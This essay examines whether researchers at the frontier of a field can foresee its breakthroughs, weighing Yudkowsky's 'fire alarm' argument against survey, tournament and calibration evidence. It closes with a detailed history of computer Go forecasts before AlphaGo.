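# Why researchers at the frontier may not foresee breakthroughs in their own field

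## What the claim is and how it can be tested

Funders, governments and companies that want to know when a technology will arrive usually ask the researchers who are trying to build it. Those researchers know the subject best, but they may not be able to predict when its next big advance will come. People most often cite the example of computer programs that play the board game Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest of these programs, guessed that machines would need maybe ten years to win without a handicap. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil.

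Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), generalized from cases like this one. He argued that researchers judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with their current tools, and that this feeling hardly changes as the breakthrough gets closer. A breakthrough can therefore seem decades away whether it is two years off or fifty.

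Yudkowsky made the claim about researchers to support another one. His essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), is about AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave a building, and he argued that no agreed signal of that sort will precede human-level AI, partly because eminent researchers will still be sincerely reporting that it feels far off. Grace (2021), whose group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, doubts that people need such an alarm. She thinks they act on accumulating evidence, though more slowly than they should. She and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how societies respond to danger, and the claim about researchers could be true whichever of them is right. But Yudkowsky also expects the situation to look much the same until very near the end,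 while Grace expects the evidence to keep changing.

### Terms

A *frontier researcher* is someone who does original technical work on the problem whose solution date people want to predict. Coulom was a frontier researcher for Go, but a professor of computer vision was not, however famous. The term covers both the team that makes the breakthrough and its rivals, though the two groups may know very different things a month beforehand.

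A *breakthrough* is a result that people in the field did not expect current methods to reach soon, and its date is that of the first public demonstration. AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October 2015, but *Nature* did not publish the result until 27 January 2016 (Akpan, 2016, *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game*). A three-month difference can decide whether a one-year forecast was right, though it hardly matters to a ten-year forecast.

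If surprise is part of the definition of a breakthrough, then every breakthrough is by definition something the field failed to expect, and finding that experts didn't foresee it proves nothing. A fair test has to start from milestones that somebody wrote down in advance, including those the field then failed to reach.

*Felt difficulty* is a researcher's sense of how hard a task is with today's tools, used to estimate how many years away a solution is. *Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 10 percent chance, about five should occur. One forecast is not enough to measure calibration, so Coulom's guess, however far off, does not by itself show that he was badly calibrated.

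### Four readings of the claim

The claim that researchers can't see breakthroughs coming can mean at least four things, which range roughly from weaker to stronger. Evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

The mildest reading of the claim is that researchers' dates are often wrong. Dated forecasts that missed by a wide margin, in either direction, would support it, and well-calibrated forecasts would count against it. But a date that turned out wrong may still have been the best answer available. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, and nothing researchers can observe changes that chance. The expected wait is twenty years, and it stays at twenty years until the breakthrough happens. Someone who always answers "about twenty years" gives the correct expected wait every time, including the last. In about one case in ten, the breakthrough would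 follow within two years of the answer (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). Good forecasters should therefore sometimes see a breakthrough soon after predicting a long wait, so a test of the claim has to consider how often this happens.

A stronger version of the claim is that researchers tend to predict breakthroughs later than they happen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, states outright that researchers persistently underestimate how quickly breakthroughs emerge. This version would be supported if clearly more than half of breakthroughs arrived before the researchers' median date, the one they think is as likely to be too early as too late. Similar numbers of early and late misses would count against it, as would a run of confident predictions of breakthroughs that never happened.

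Levermore devised a neat way to check for direction. Levermore (2023) took the dates that surveyed experts had given for a set of AI milestones and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. He then asked how the score would have changed if the experts had put every milestone proportionally nearer or farther away. If moving all the dates earlier improves the score, the experts' dates were too late, and vice versa. The method scores every milestone on the list, reached or not, which avoids a bias in more casual counts. Ten years after a survey, the milestones that came early have been reached, but those that will run late have not happened yet. Anyone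 who counts only the reached milestones will therefore find that experts were too pessimistic, almost regardless of whether they were.

The next reading is that frontier researchers predict breakthroughs less accurately than informed outsiders, or than *trend extrapolation*, which means extending a measured series, such as the playing strength of Go programs by year, without judging how hard the problem is. This can be tested only by comparing forecasts made on the same questions on the same day. The claim gains support if the outsiders or the trend score better, and loses support if the researchers match or beat both. Researchers could predict too late a date for every breakthrough and still score best, if the other forecasts were even later.

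The rival forecast must also be made before the event, because afterward somebody can nearly always find an outsider who predicted it or a curve that passes through the right year. Even a curve drawn in good faith depends on choices, such as whether to account for hardware and team size. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published just before AlphaGo's March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, Brundage pointed out that DeepMind had used far more hardware and a much larger team than earlier Go projects. A trend based on those smaller projects would not have accounted for the extra effort, and Brundage thought it unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from a trend that did.

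On the strongest reading, "far off" carries no information. Researchers say it when the breakthrough is thirty years away and when it is two years away, so hearing it should not change anyone's estimate. This reading is the closest to Yudkowsky's own. He allowed that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, but complained that they would say the same thing either way. The no-information reading is in tension with the too-late reading. If researchers were reliably late by some factor, their forecasts would be informative once corrected, just as a clock that always runs an hour slow is useful because you can add the hour. Forecasts that carry no information cannot be corrected this way.

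The stopped-clock claim would be weakened if milestones that researchers call near tended to arrive before those they call distant. Levermore tested this too, by shuffling the experts' dates at random among the milestones and scoring the result. Shuffling keeps the same dates but breaks the link between each date and its event, so if the real forecasts score no better than the shuffled ones, the experts knew nothing about which milestone would come when. He reported only one random shuffle, and repeating it many times would make the test firmer. Even a good score would not settle Yudkowsky's claim, which was about large advances, because researchers may rank thirty modest tasks in a sensible order and still have no idea when the one large advance will come.

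### What each kind of evidence can show

Four bodies of evidence bear on these readings. The most familiar is the event record, which documents who expected what before a well-known breakthrough. These records include names, dates and often reasons, so they can show that a particular expert didn't foresee a breakthrough, and sometimes why. One good case is enough to refute the idea that people close to the work always see breakthroughs coming. But event records can't show how often experts are surprised, because whoever compiled them chose the events for being surprising and the quotations for showing surprise.

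AlphaGo is an example of the second kind of choosing. In the abstract of the paper announcing the result, Silver (2016) and his colleagues at DeepMind called it "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". They do not name there who thought so, and a team has little incentive to look for people who expected its result sooner. Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go, and thought the claims of a long wait arguably rested on cherry-picked and unscientific polls.

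Old quotations can be inaccurate as well as selective. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, examined a famous quotation from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The article quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The same article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser also examined a collection of individual AI forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012. Both sides have missing references. Yudkowsky admitted in his essay that he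 had lost the citation for one of the remarks he attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi.

Researchers also disagree with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. For most breakthroughs, then, a careful search will find one expert who was surprised and another who was not, and an event record that contains only one of them is incomplete.

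Surveys deal with the selection problem by asking hundreds or thousands of researchers the same questions in advance. They can show what the field as a whole expected at a given time, and how much its members disagreed. But their forecasts mostly haven't been scored, because many of the questions concern events decades away. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting human-level AI. Questions about nearer milestones do come due, which is how Levermore could score some. Surveys also reach relatively few frontier researchers in the sense defined above. For example, a specialist in speech recognition is an informed outsider when answering a question about robots.

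The wording of a survey question can also affect the forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes asking either for the year by which an event has a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening, or for the probability that it happens by a given year. A consistent forecaster's answers to both versions would lie on the same probability curve, but the respondents answered the two versions differently. The survey team knew of no clear guidance on which version gives more accurate answers. A survey's median date therefore depends partly on how the question was asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a larger survey, similarly warns that its respondents are experts in AI but have no known unusual skill at forecasting. The same passage still ranks them among the people best placed to make an informed guess. The paper clearly doesn't accept the no-information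 reading, though a survey that nobody has scored can't refute it.

Forecasting tournaments supply the missing scores. Organisers set questions that will have a definite answer on a definite date, collect probabilities, and score them once the answers are known. In mid-2021, for example, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict how well AI systems would do on two *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks used to score such systems. Some tournaments include both domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate forecasts on general questions. That makes tournaments the best available evidence on whether researchers forecast worse than outsiders, although a domain expert is not necessarily a frontier researcher.

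Tournaments tend to test short-range forecasts because participants and organisers want answers within a few years and benchmarks soon stop being useful. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right and can no longer be distinguished by their scores. Accuracy in predicting next year's score is therefore little evidence of accuracy over thirty years. Fifty tournament questions on AI also provide less evidence than fifty independent questions would, because one unexpectedly good year for the whole field can make the same forecasters wrong on most of them.

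The remaining evidence comes from studies outside AI that compare experts' predictions with outcomes in politics, science and other fields. Investigators there have had decades to collect outcomes, and they can put the same question to specialists, laypeople and a simple formula, which gives them a control that the history of a single breakthrough lacks. The results are hard to apply to frontier research because the forecasters there can affect what they forecast. A political scientist who forecasts an election does not affect the result, but a frontier researcher who forecasts a breakthrough may bring it about, or decide that it is too far off to be worth attempting.

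## Why working researchers might misjudge how close a breakthrough is

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on peak knowledge, meaning what the people with the most expertise and the best ideas know. A typical researcher reads the published papers but doesn't know which unpublished ideas already work in the leading project, so her own view of what is possible is weak evidence about the date. Yudkowsky thinks few people allow for this.

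Yudkowsky illustrates this with Enrico Fermi, whose team ran the first nuclear reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* dates this to 3:42 p.m. on 2 December 1942. Three months earlier, Yudkowsky writes, Fermi no longer thought that nuclear energy was far off, because he knew everything the project knew and could see how to do it. A physicist outside the project could still have predicted that nuclear energy was fifty years away while the reactor was running.

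Outsiders could still tell that the atomic bomb was nearer than before, even if they couldn't predict when it would arrive. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash (1986) studied how people, mainly in the United States, reacted in 1939 to the discovery that a uranium nucleus can split. He found it was common knowledge that a bomb had come closer. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union each had a nuclear weapons programme before Hiroshima.

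### The Wright and Fermi remarks

Yudkowsky also argues that even leading researchers often don't see a breakthrough coming until very late. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. In early 1939, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at 10 percent, and his reactor produced one less than four years later.

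Both remarks are weaker evidence than they look. The Wright quotation dates from 1908, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, seven years after the event it recalls. In the same passage, which Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* reproduces, Wright added that he had distrusted himself ever since and avoided predictions. But in January 1908 he was defending a prediction in a letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, where he wrote that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also recalled, with some satisfaction, that three aviation enthusiasts had expected success too soon, predicting that somebody in France would surpass the Wrights' feats within three months, and that two years had since passed.

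Fermi's figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi first dismissed the idea with "Nuts!", then called it a "remote possibility", and gave the number only when their colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, points out that 10 percent may have been a good estimate, since events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. A reader of his article replied that listeners who hear "remote possibility" don't think of 10 percent. If experts routinely use such words for chances that high, the public can't learn much from them even when their private estimates are sound. Asking for a number, as Rabi did, would partly fix this failure of communication.

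Fermi was doubtful because he didn't know whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which a chain reaction requires. His doubt, too, had little to do with how hard the problem felt. Once Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn had the equipment, they detected the neutrons in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939.

Szilard's own behaviour a few weeks earlier fits Yudkowsky's argument better. He had believed in the chain reaction for longer than anyone else, but he gave up looking for an element that could sustain one when his experiments on indium failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, because he couldn't make the process work. At about the same time, the chemist Otto Hahn split uranium in another laboratory. Szilard heard about it early in January and saw at once that a chain reaction might be possible after all. By the end of the month he had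 asked for the patent back.

### Three reasons for "far off"

According to Yudkowsky, the heads of AI laboratories tend to give the same three reasons in popular articles for thinking human-level AI is a long way off. They don't know how to build it with present technology, they find even today's modest projects very hard, and they see every day how stupid their systems still are.

Szilard withdrew his patent on the nuclear chain reaction because he could not see how to produce one. A researcher can be in this position when nobody knows how to solve a problem, but also when someone in another laboratory has just solved it. Yudkowsky argues that to know a breakthrough is decades away, you would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to get, and people rarely know that until they have nearly all the pieces.

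Researchers may also focus too much on one approach. In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that pessimists pick a single route to a technology and find a step that will probably fail, although only one of many routes needs to work. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success within twenty years. A specialist who examines any one of them will correctly conclude that it will probably fail, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. That chance is lower if the routes share an obstacle. If all ten depend on the same missing idea, it can't be higher than the chance that somebody finds that idea.

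Researchers who say their work is very hard are describing how hard it is with this year's tools. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years it takes for something at the limit of what the whole field can do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate student can do in a week. The most common answer was five. He didn't know the respondents' credentials, but the figure matched his own experience. Graphics chips had improved, free software had replaced a lot of hand-written code, and new training techniques made networks learn more reliably. A researcher who estimates how long human-level AI would take with today's tools therefore leaves out the better tools that people will use for most of the job.

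The student in this example also has the advantage of knowing that the result is possible and roughly how somebody got it, which makes reproducing it easier than finding it. So the five-year figure shows that tasks which now take specialists months will probably soon be routine, but it is weaker evidence about tasks nobody can do at all.

Yudkowsky argues that researchers don't notice their work getting easier, and so don't adjust their forecasts, because their jobs change along with their tools. Nobody pays a specialist to do what a student can do in a week, so when a task becomes easy, she moves on to one that is still hard. Her work feels about as difficult as it did five years ago, however fast the field has moved. If she waits for it to feel easy before she predicts a breakthrough, she will be too late. She can avoid this by also tracking how long the same task takes over time. If a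 task took her team a year in 2012 and takes a student a week in 2017, she has measured some progress and can try to extrapolate from it.

Yudkowsky thinks Ernest Rutherford was making the same complaint about hard work in 1933, when he called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Physicists then had to split atoms laboriously by bombarding them with other particles. Yudkowsky describes the remark as being about fission, which nobody had yet discovered. Aird raises the possibility that Rutherford was playing down an idea he thought dangerous, in which case the remark wasn't an honest forecast. Szilard came up with the chain reaction partly in response to the remark, which therefore contributed to its own refutation.

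Researchers who say "the systems are still stupid" are drawing on direct experience, since they see more of the systems' failures than outsiders do. Yudkowsky objects that this impression changes too late to be useful. Once engineers know how to build an ability, it stops looking like intelligence to them, and they notice the abilities that are still missing. He argues that researchers will be impressed by a machine's general intelligence only when the machine already has it.

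He adds that even real successes are hard to interpret. People guess how much intelligence each task requires, and the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those where people overestimated it most. Some people thought a computer would need to come closer to general intelligence to win the world chess championship. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they learned mostly that a machine can play superb chess without that progress.

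It isn't clear that the impression always comes so late. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, one reader of the essay remarked that it seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether it was already human-level AI. Conversation can impress people well before a machine matches them at most kinds of mental work. Earlier, in 2017, a commenter named Sarah, who worked on AI applications, wrote that systems were still very weak at carrying over what they had learned from one problem to another. That was good evidence that human-level AI had not arrived. To estimate when it would, she would also have needed to know how quickly such weaknesses tend to disappear, and she said she couldn't predict how long the necessary theoretical breakthroughs would take.

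### What "I do not see how" is worth

How much should a forecast change when a researcher says she can't see how to do something? It depends on how much more often researchers say this when the breakthrough is distant than when it is close. Suppose it is either thirty years away or two years away, and that before hearing from anyone you give "two years" a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that 95 percent of researchers would say "I do not see how" thirty years ahead, while the other 5 percent wrongly think they do see how. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

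P(near | "I do not see how") = (0.10 × *q*) / (0.10 × *q* + 0.90 × 0.95)

where *q* is the share of researchers who would still say it two years ahead.

If *q* is 80 percent, the chance that the breakthrough is near falls only from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent, so you have learned almost nothing from the researcher's pessimism. If *q* is only 20 percent, because most researchers can see how to do it by then, the chance falls to about 2.3 percent, and her pessimism is much stronger evidence. The percentages are invented, but they show that Yudkowsky's argument depends on *q* being high, which means that few of the people you might ask would already know two years before the event.

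A researcher who says she *does* see how to reach the breakthrough is much more informative than one who says she doesn't. With *q* at 80 percent, one in five researchers would say they see how two years ahead, and one in twenty would say so thirty years ahead. Hearing one researcher say so raises the chance that the breakthrough is near from 10 percent to about 31 percent. In a field where most people are ignorant of the leading work, one confident optimist should therefore move a forecast more than one confident pessimist, even though some optimists are wrong.

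Asking more people also changes the calculation. If twenty researchers independently say "I do not see how", and *q* is 80 percent for each, the chance that the breakthrough is near drops below half of 1 percent. But researchers read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so their answers are unlikely to be independent. If all twenty are outside the leading project and lack the same piece of knowledge for the same reason, the other nineteen answers add almost nothing to the first. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on how the knowledge is spread. A survey of the whole field can miss a method known only to a handful of people in one secretive project, but it should pick up a breakthrough that several competing groups are close to and discuss freely.

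Yudkowsky's history gives only a rough idea of how high *q* is in practice. Fermi doubted the chain reaction nearly four years before it was achieved and was confident three months before, so he changed his mind in between. Yudkowsky's evidence for the two-year mark is Wright's recollection and the Fermi remark whose source he had lost.

Aird guesses that the four anecdotes were collected by people who wanted to show that experts fail and went looking for striking examples. They would probably have found four whether experts' technology forecasts were right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent, so the anecdotes are very weak evidence of how reliable those forecasts are. Four failures among the first four forecasts in a random sample would be much stronger evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that even hand-picked cases set a minimum for how often surprises happen. If history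 holds only about a hundred really important technologies, and flight and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2 percent of them caught almost the whole world by surprise. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, though it doesn't show that surprise is normal.

### The twenty-sided die

One of the first replies to Yudkowsky's essay came from a commenter called Scott, whom another reader identified as the head of MIRI's Agent Foundations team. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1. The expected number of rolls, *E*, is easy to work out. You always make the first roll, and with probability 19/20 it fails and leaves you exactly where you started:

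*E* = 1 + (19/20) × *E*, so *E* = 20

Each roll of the die is independent, so you expect to need twenty more rolls whether you have failed five times or fifty. You will still expect twenty more just before the roll that succeeds. You can predict now that your estimate will be badly wrong at that moment, but you can't prevent it. Scott thought that people should study the example until they saw that nothing was wrong with it.

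If a breakthrough has a steady 5 percent chance of happening each year, the average wait is twenty years, but there is about a 10 percent chance that it will happen within two. An early breakthrough therefore doesn't prove that researchers made a mistake. Suppose a hundred researchers working on a hundred such problems all say "twenty years". About ten of the problems will be solved within two years, and somebody who looks only at those will see what looks like a record of expert failure, although every forecast was sound. To show that the researchers were badly calibrated, you would have to follow all hundred problems and find that, say, thirty were solved within two years.

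The example also limits what researchers can reasonably predict. If the chance really is 5 percent a year, the chance of a breakthrough within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and it passes 50 percent in the fourteenth year. Anyone who says "twenty years" and means that nothing will happen in the next ten is not reasoning like someone rolling a die. Scott and Yudkowsky are close on this point. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters in history said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along, and he objects to people who are confident it will take decades.

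Another commenter objected that AI is unlike a die because people can study it and learn more about what is coming. This is the comparison's real weakness. Suppose a breakthrough needs four advances in sequence, each taking five years on average. The expected wait again starts at twenty years, but it falls to five once three advances are complete. A researcher who can count the completed steps and still predicts twenty years is making an error that the comparison with a die does not justify.

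Yudkowsky writes that after the next big advance toward human-level AI, nobody will know how many more the field needs. If he is right, the die is a good model of the problem as researchers see it, and they are reasonable to give the same answer year after year. But that answer contains no information about when the breakthrough will come, which is his criticism of it. The die argument therefore defends researchers' reasoning, but it also supports the strongest version of the claim that they may not foresee breakthroughs.

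### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a more general reason to doubt forecasts of this kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow, so we cannot predict the future course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument in full.

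Popper's argument depends on its middle step, which he thought convincing in itself. If knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will first learn tomorrow. A physicist in 1930 would have needed to know about fission to predict, with good reasons, how a nuclear reactor would work, and would then already have made the discovery. Yudkowsky's point about the missing pieces of the puzzle is similar, since knowing exactly what is missing nearly amounts to having it.

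Popper's argument is sound, but it applies only to the content of a discovery. People can often predict what a technology will do without knowing how it will work, for example by extrapolating a trend. A new method might break the trend, but Popper's argument doesn't rule out such forecasts, or well-calibrated probabilities such as a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough within two years. It also doesn't support the claim that researchers are biased. If nobody can foresee new knowledge, predicting human-level AI in five years is as unjustified as predicting it in fifty.

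Popper also made an argument that applies to trends. In a passage that the blog Farnam Street quotes, he wrote that watching one unique process cannot tell us how it will develop. However carefully you observe a single caterpillar, you won't learn that it will turn into a butterfly. Human-level AI could be like this, because nobody has watched another civilization develop it. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same point about AlphaGo. With statistics from a thousand other Earths, we might know how many years usually separate victory at Go from human-level AI, but we have only one Earth. This is less of a problem for smaller breakthroughs, because there have been many of them, in AI and elsewhere, and past cases can tell us something useful about the next one.

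### Trends, unpublished results and missing models

Yudkowsky's account may leave out too much of what researchers know. They feel how hard the work is, but they also see benchmark scores rise over the years. They know how much computing power their group will have next year, and they hear about results before publication. DeepMind's team knew about AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui three months before the public did. A researcher who uses all of this is extrapolating trends from better data than outsiders have.

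Sarah's reply to the essay gives an example of such knowledge from 2017. On benchmarks where the field had made progress, she usually saw performance improve in proportion to processing power, and so exponentially over time. She took this to mean steady progress in one domain after another, mostly from more computation, and doubted that new algorithms had made much difference. She also kept an informal tally while reading new papers from the top conferences, and was impressed by what systems could do about as often as she was surprised by what they still couldn't. If researchers were always too pessimistic, most of her surprises should have been at what systems could do. This is one person's impression, but it is the right kind of evidence because she counted disappointments as well as successes.

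However, she had much less to say about dates. Most of her feelings that AI was far away came without timelines, and when people pressed her for numbers, her answers contradicted each other. Yudkowsky suspected something similar of researchers generally. He thought that most of the confident talk about AI being far away wasn't based on any model. He replied to the objection that researchers may have such models by saying that they seldom write them down, and that he had never read one that corrected for the danger of judging distance by present difficulty. As further evidence, he cited a survey in which a change of wording moved the median date for full automation from 44 years away to 121.

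Yudkowsky had also tried to test this at a conference. After a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. There was a silence, then two tentative answers, one of them about Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding. He reasoned that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to name something impossible in two.

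The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who agreed with most of the essay, thought this inference unfair. In *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* (2017), he explains that an honest panellist would have to decide whether "very confident" means 90 percent or 99 percent, then search through many possible tasks for the least impressive one that meets the standard. She would also have to consider that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, is in the room and may set his staff to work on whatever she names. She gains very little by answering, and people will laugh if she turns out to be wrong. You would expect somebody with a good model to be silent if she had never had to answer that question before.

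Mowshowitz also denied that a long-range forecast has to rest on short-range ones. A researcher might believe that machine learning will master many more tasks but never lead to human-level AI, because that requires a different kind of thinking. This belief implies very little about the next two years. One of his readers compared it to climate science, which can predict long-term trends without predicting the weather. But climate scientists have written down models that they can check against past data, and the panellists had not done this. It is also hard for anyone else to test a belief that no result in the next two years could change.

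In the end Mowshowitz suspected that incentives explained more than missing models did. If you say that human-level AI is near and it doesn't come, you look foolish, and if it does come, nobody will care what you said. On this view some researchers privately expect a breakthrough sooner than they admit. Comparing anonymous answers with public statements could help to separate this explanation from felt difficulty. The anonymous answers should give earlier dates if researchers are protecting their reputations, and about the same dates if the work just feels hard to them.

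Some forecasters have since started to publish the kind of model that Yudkowsky found lacking. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself at an accelerating rate within two to ten years, and cites separate timeline and takeoff forecasts for its reasoning. Others can now dispute individual assumptions and later check the dates. But the group specialises in forecasting, so its work is not evidence that the people who build AI systems use anything similar when asked how far away the next breakthrough is.

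## Computer Go before AlphaGo: who expected what

Well before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, several people had predicted when a computer would win at Go, and some explained their reasoning. To judge their reasons, it helps to know what limited the programs.

### Why Go was hard

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to control more of the board than the other and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. A chess program picks its move by searching through the legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and then scoring the resulting positions. Neither the search nor the scoring worked well in Go.

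Possible sequences of moves in Go multiply too fast for a program to search them all. In *Go-bot, Go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who developed a Go program called Fuego, estimated that a player has roughly 40 possible moves per turn in chess and more than 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 2.6 million positions in chess (40⁴) and 3.9 billion in Go (250⁴).

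Scoring positions was an even harder problem. A chess program can add up the pieces, counting a pawn as one point and a knight as three. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue, wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that Deep Blue's scoring formula was probably no better than a middling amateur's judgement, but that the machine could apply it to 200 million positions a second. In Go a stone counts only if it is "alive", meaning that the opponent can't capture it. Hsu estimated that a program might have to search up to a million positions to find out whether one group of stones is alive. A typical game can have more than ten such groups on the board at once, and they affect one another.

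From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors barely helped Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Go programs had no good way to use the extra speed, whereas chess programs could use it to look further ahead.

### Random games

*Monte Carlo tree search* got around the scoring problem by playing games to the end, so the program never had to score an unfinished one. The program chooses a candidate move, finishes the game with random moves for both sides, and records who won. It then adds the result to the statistics of every position it passed through, extends its tree of moves by one position, and starts again. If it wins 73 percent of the random games that follow one move and 54 percent of those that follow another, the first move is probably better.

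Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its simulations on moves that have done well, and some on moves it has hardly tried. At the end it plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is better evidence of a good move than 7 wins in 10.

Researchers applied the idea to Go in earnest around 2005 and 2006, and programs improved quickly. In 2009 Fuego, which had no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board the programs still needed a *handicap*, extra stones that the weaker player places at the start. The archived encyclopedia article *Computer Go* lists a 2010 win with seven stones against a 5-dan professional (professional ranks run from 1 to 9 dan). In 2012 a program called Zen beat a 9-dan player with four stones, and in 2013 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat another 9-dan player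 with four stones.

Then the handicap stopped falling. Martin Müller, one of Fuego's developers, described a September 2015 contest in Taiwan on his blog, *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* (2015). Three programs played professionals with handicaps of four, five and six stones, and lost about as often as they would if those handicaps were roughly right. A month later AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without a handicap.

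### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. The *policy network* suggests likely moves, so the search has fewer branches to follow, and the *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to follow every branch to the end of the game (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*).

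DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time. The network then played thousands of games against versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to favor moves that had led to wins, a method called *reinforcement learning*. Self-play games also provided the training data for the value network, whose task was to judge any Go position. Silver and Hassabis wrote that people had believed this task to be impossible.

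Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the best other programs, and it still beat them after giving them four free moves. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

### The forecasts

The table compares each forecast with March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade, by four games to one. Levy's forecast comes from his HuffPost UK article *The Games Computers Play*, and Hsu's from IEEE Spectrum. The forecasts by Yamashita, Coulom and Bowling come from Brundage, who wrote in the weeks before that match. The anonymous guess comes from *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a forum discussion about the program Zen reaching the amateur rank of 5 dan on KGS, a server where people and programs play ranked games.

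| Who | When | Forecast | Reasoning | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Levy, former Scottish chess champion and specialist in game programs | About 1994 to 2015 | About 2035 | Experts can't explain their judgement, so programmers can't copy it | 19 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue designer | 2007 | By 2017 | Brute force, on a machine a million times faster than Deep Blue | Right date, wrong method |
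| Hiroshi Yamashita, author of the Go program Aya | 2011 | About 2015 | Extended the rising strength of Go programs | About a year too early |
| A Go player on a forum | About 2011 | Maybe ten years | Zen had climbed from 1 dan to 5 dan in about two years | About five years too late |
| Audience at the Turing centenary | June 2012 | Almost all hands at ten years or more | None recorded, but Ken Thompson had just warned against optimism | Apparently too late |
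| A textbook on reinforcement learning | 2012 | No date | Programs can't accurately learn the value of Go positions | Named the obstacle that AlphaGo overcame |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | Maybe ten years | Brundage reports none | About eight years too late |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, developers of Fuego | July 2014 | "Eventually" | Add a little Go knowledge to tree search | No date to score |
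| Michael Bowling, who essentially solved a form of poker | 2015 | Five years at most | Brundage reports none | Right |

Hsu was right about the date, though the method he had in mind wasn't the one that worked. He expected a single chip to be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, several hundred such chips working together to give another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chip-making to give a third factor of 100. He also described ways to skip most branches of the search and to store results about a group of stones so that the program could reuse them. He noted that all the leading Go programmers belittled brute force, as chess programmers had until the late 1970s.

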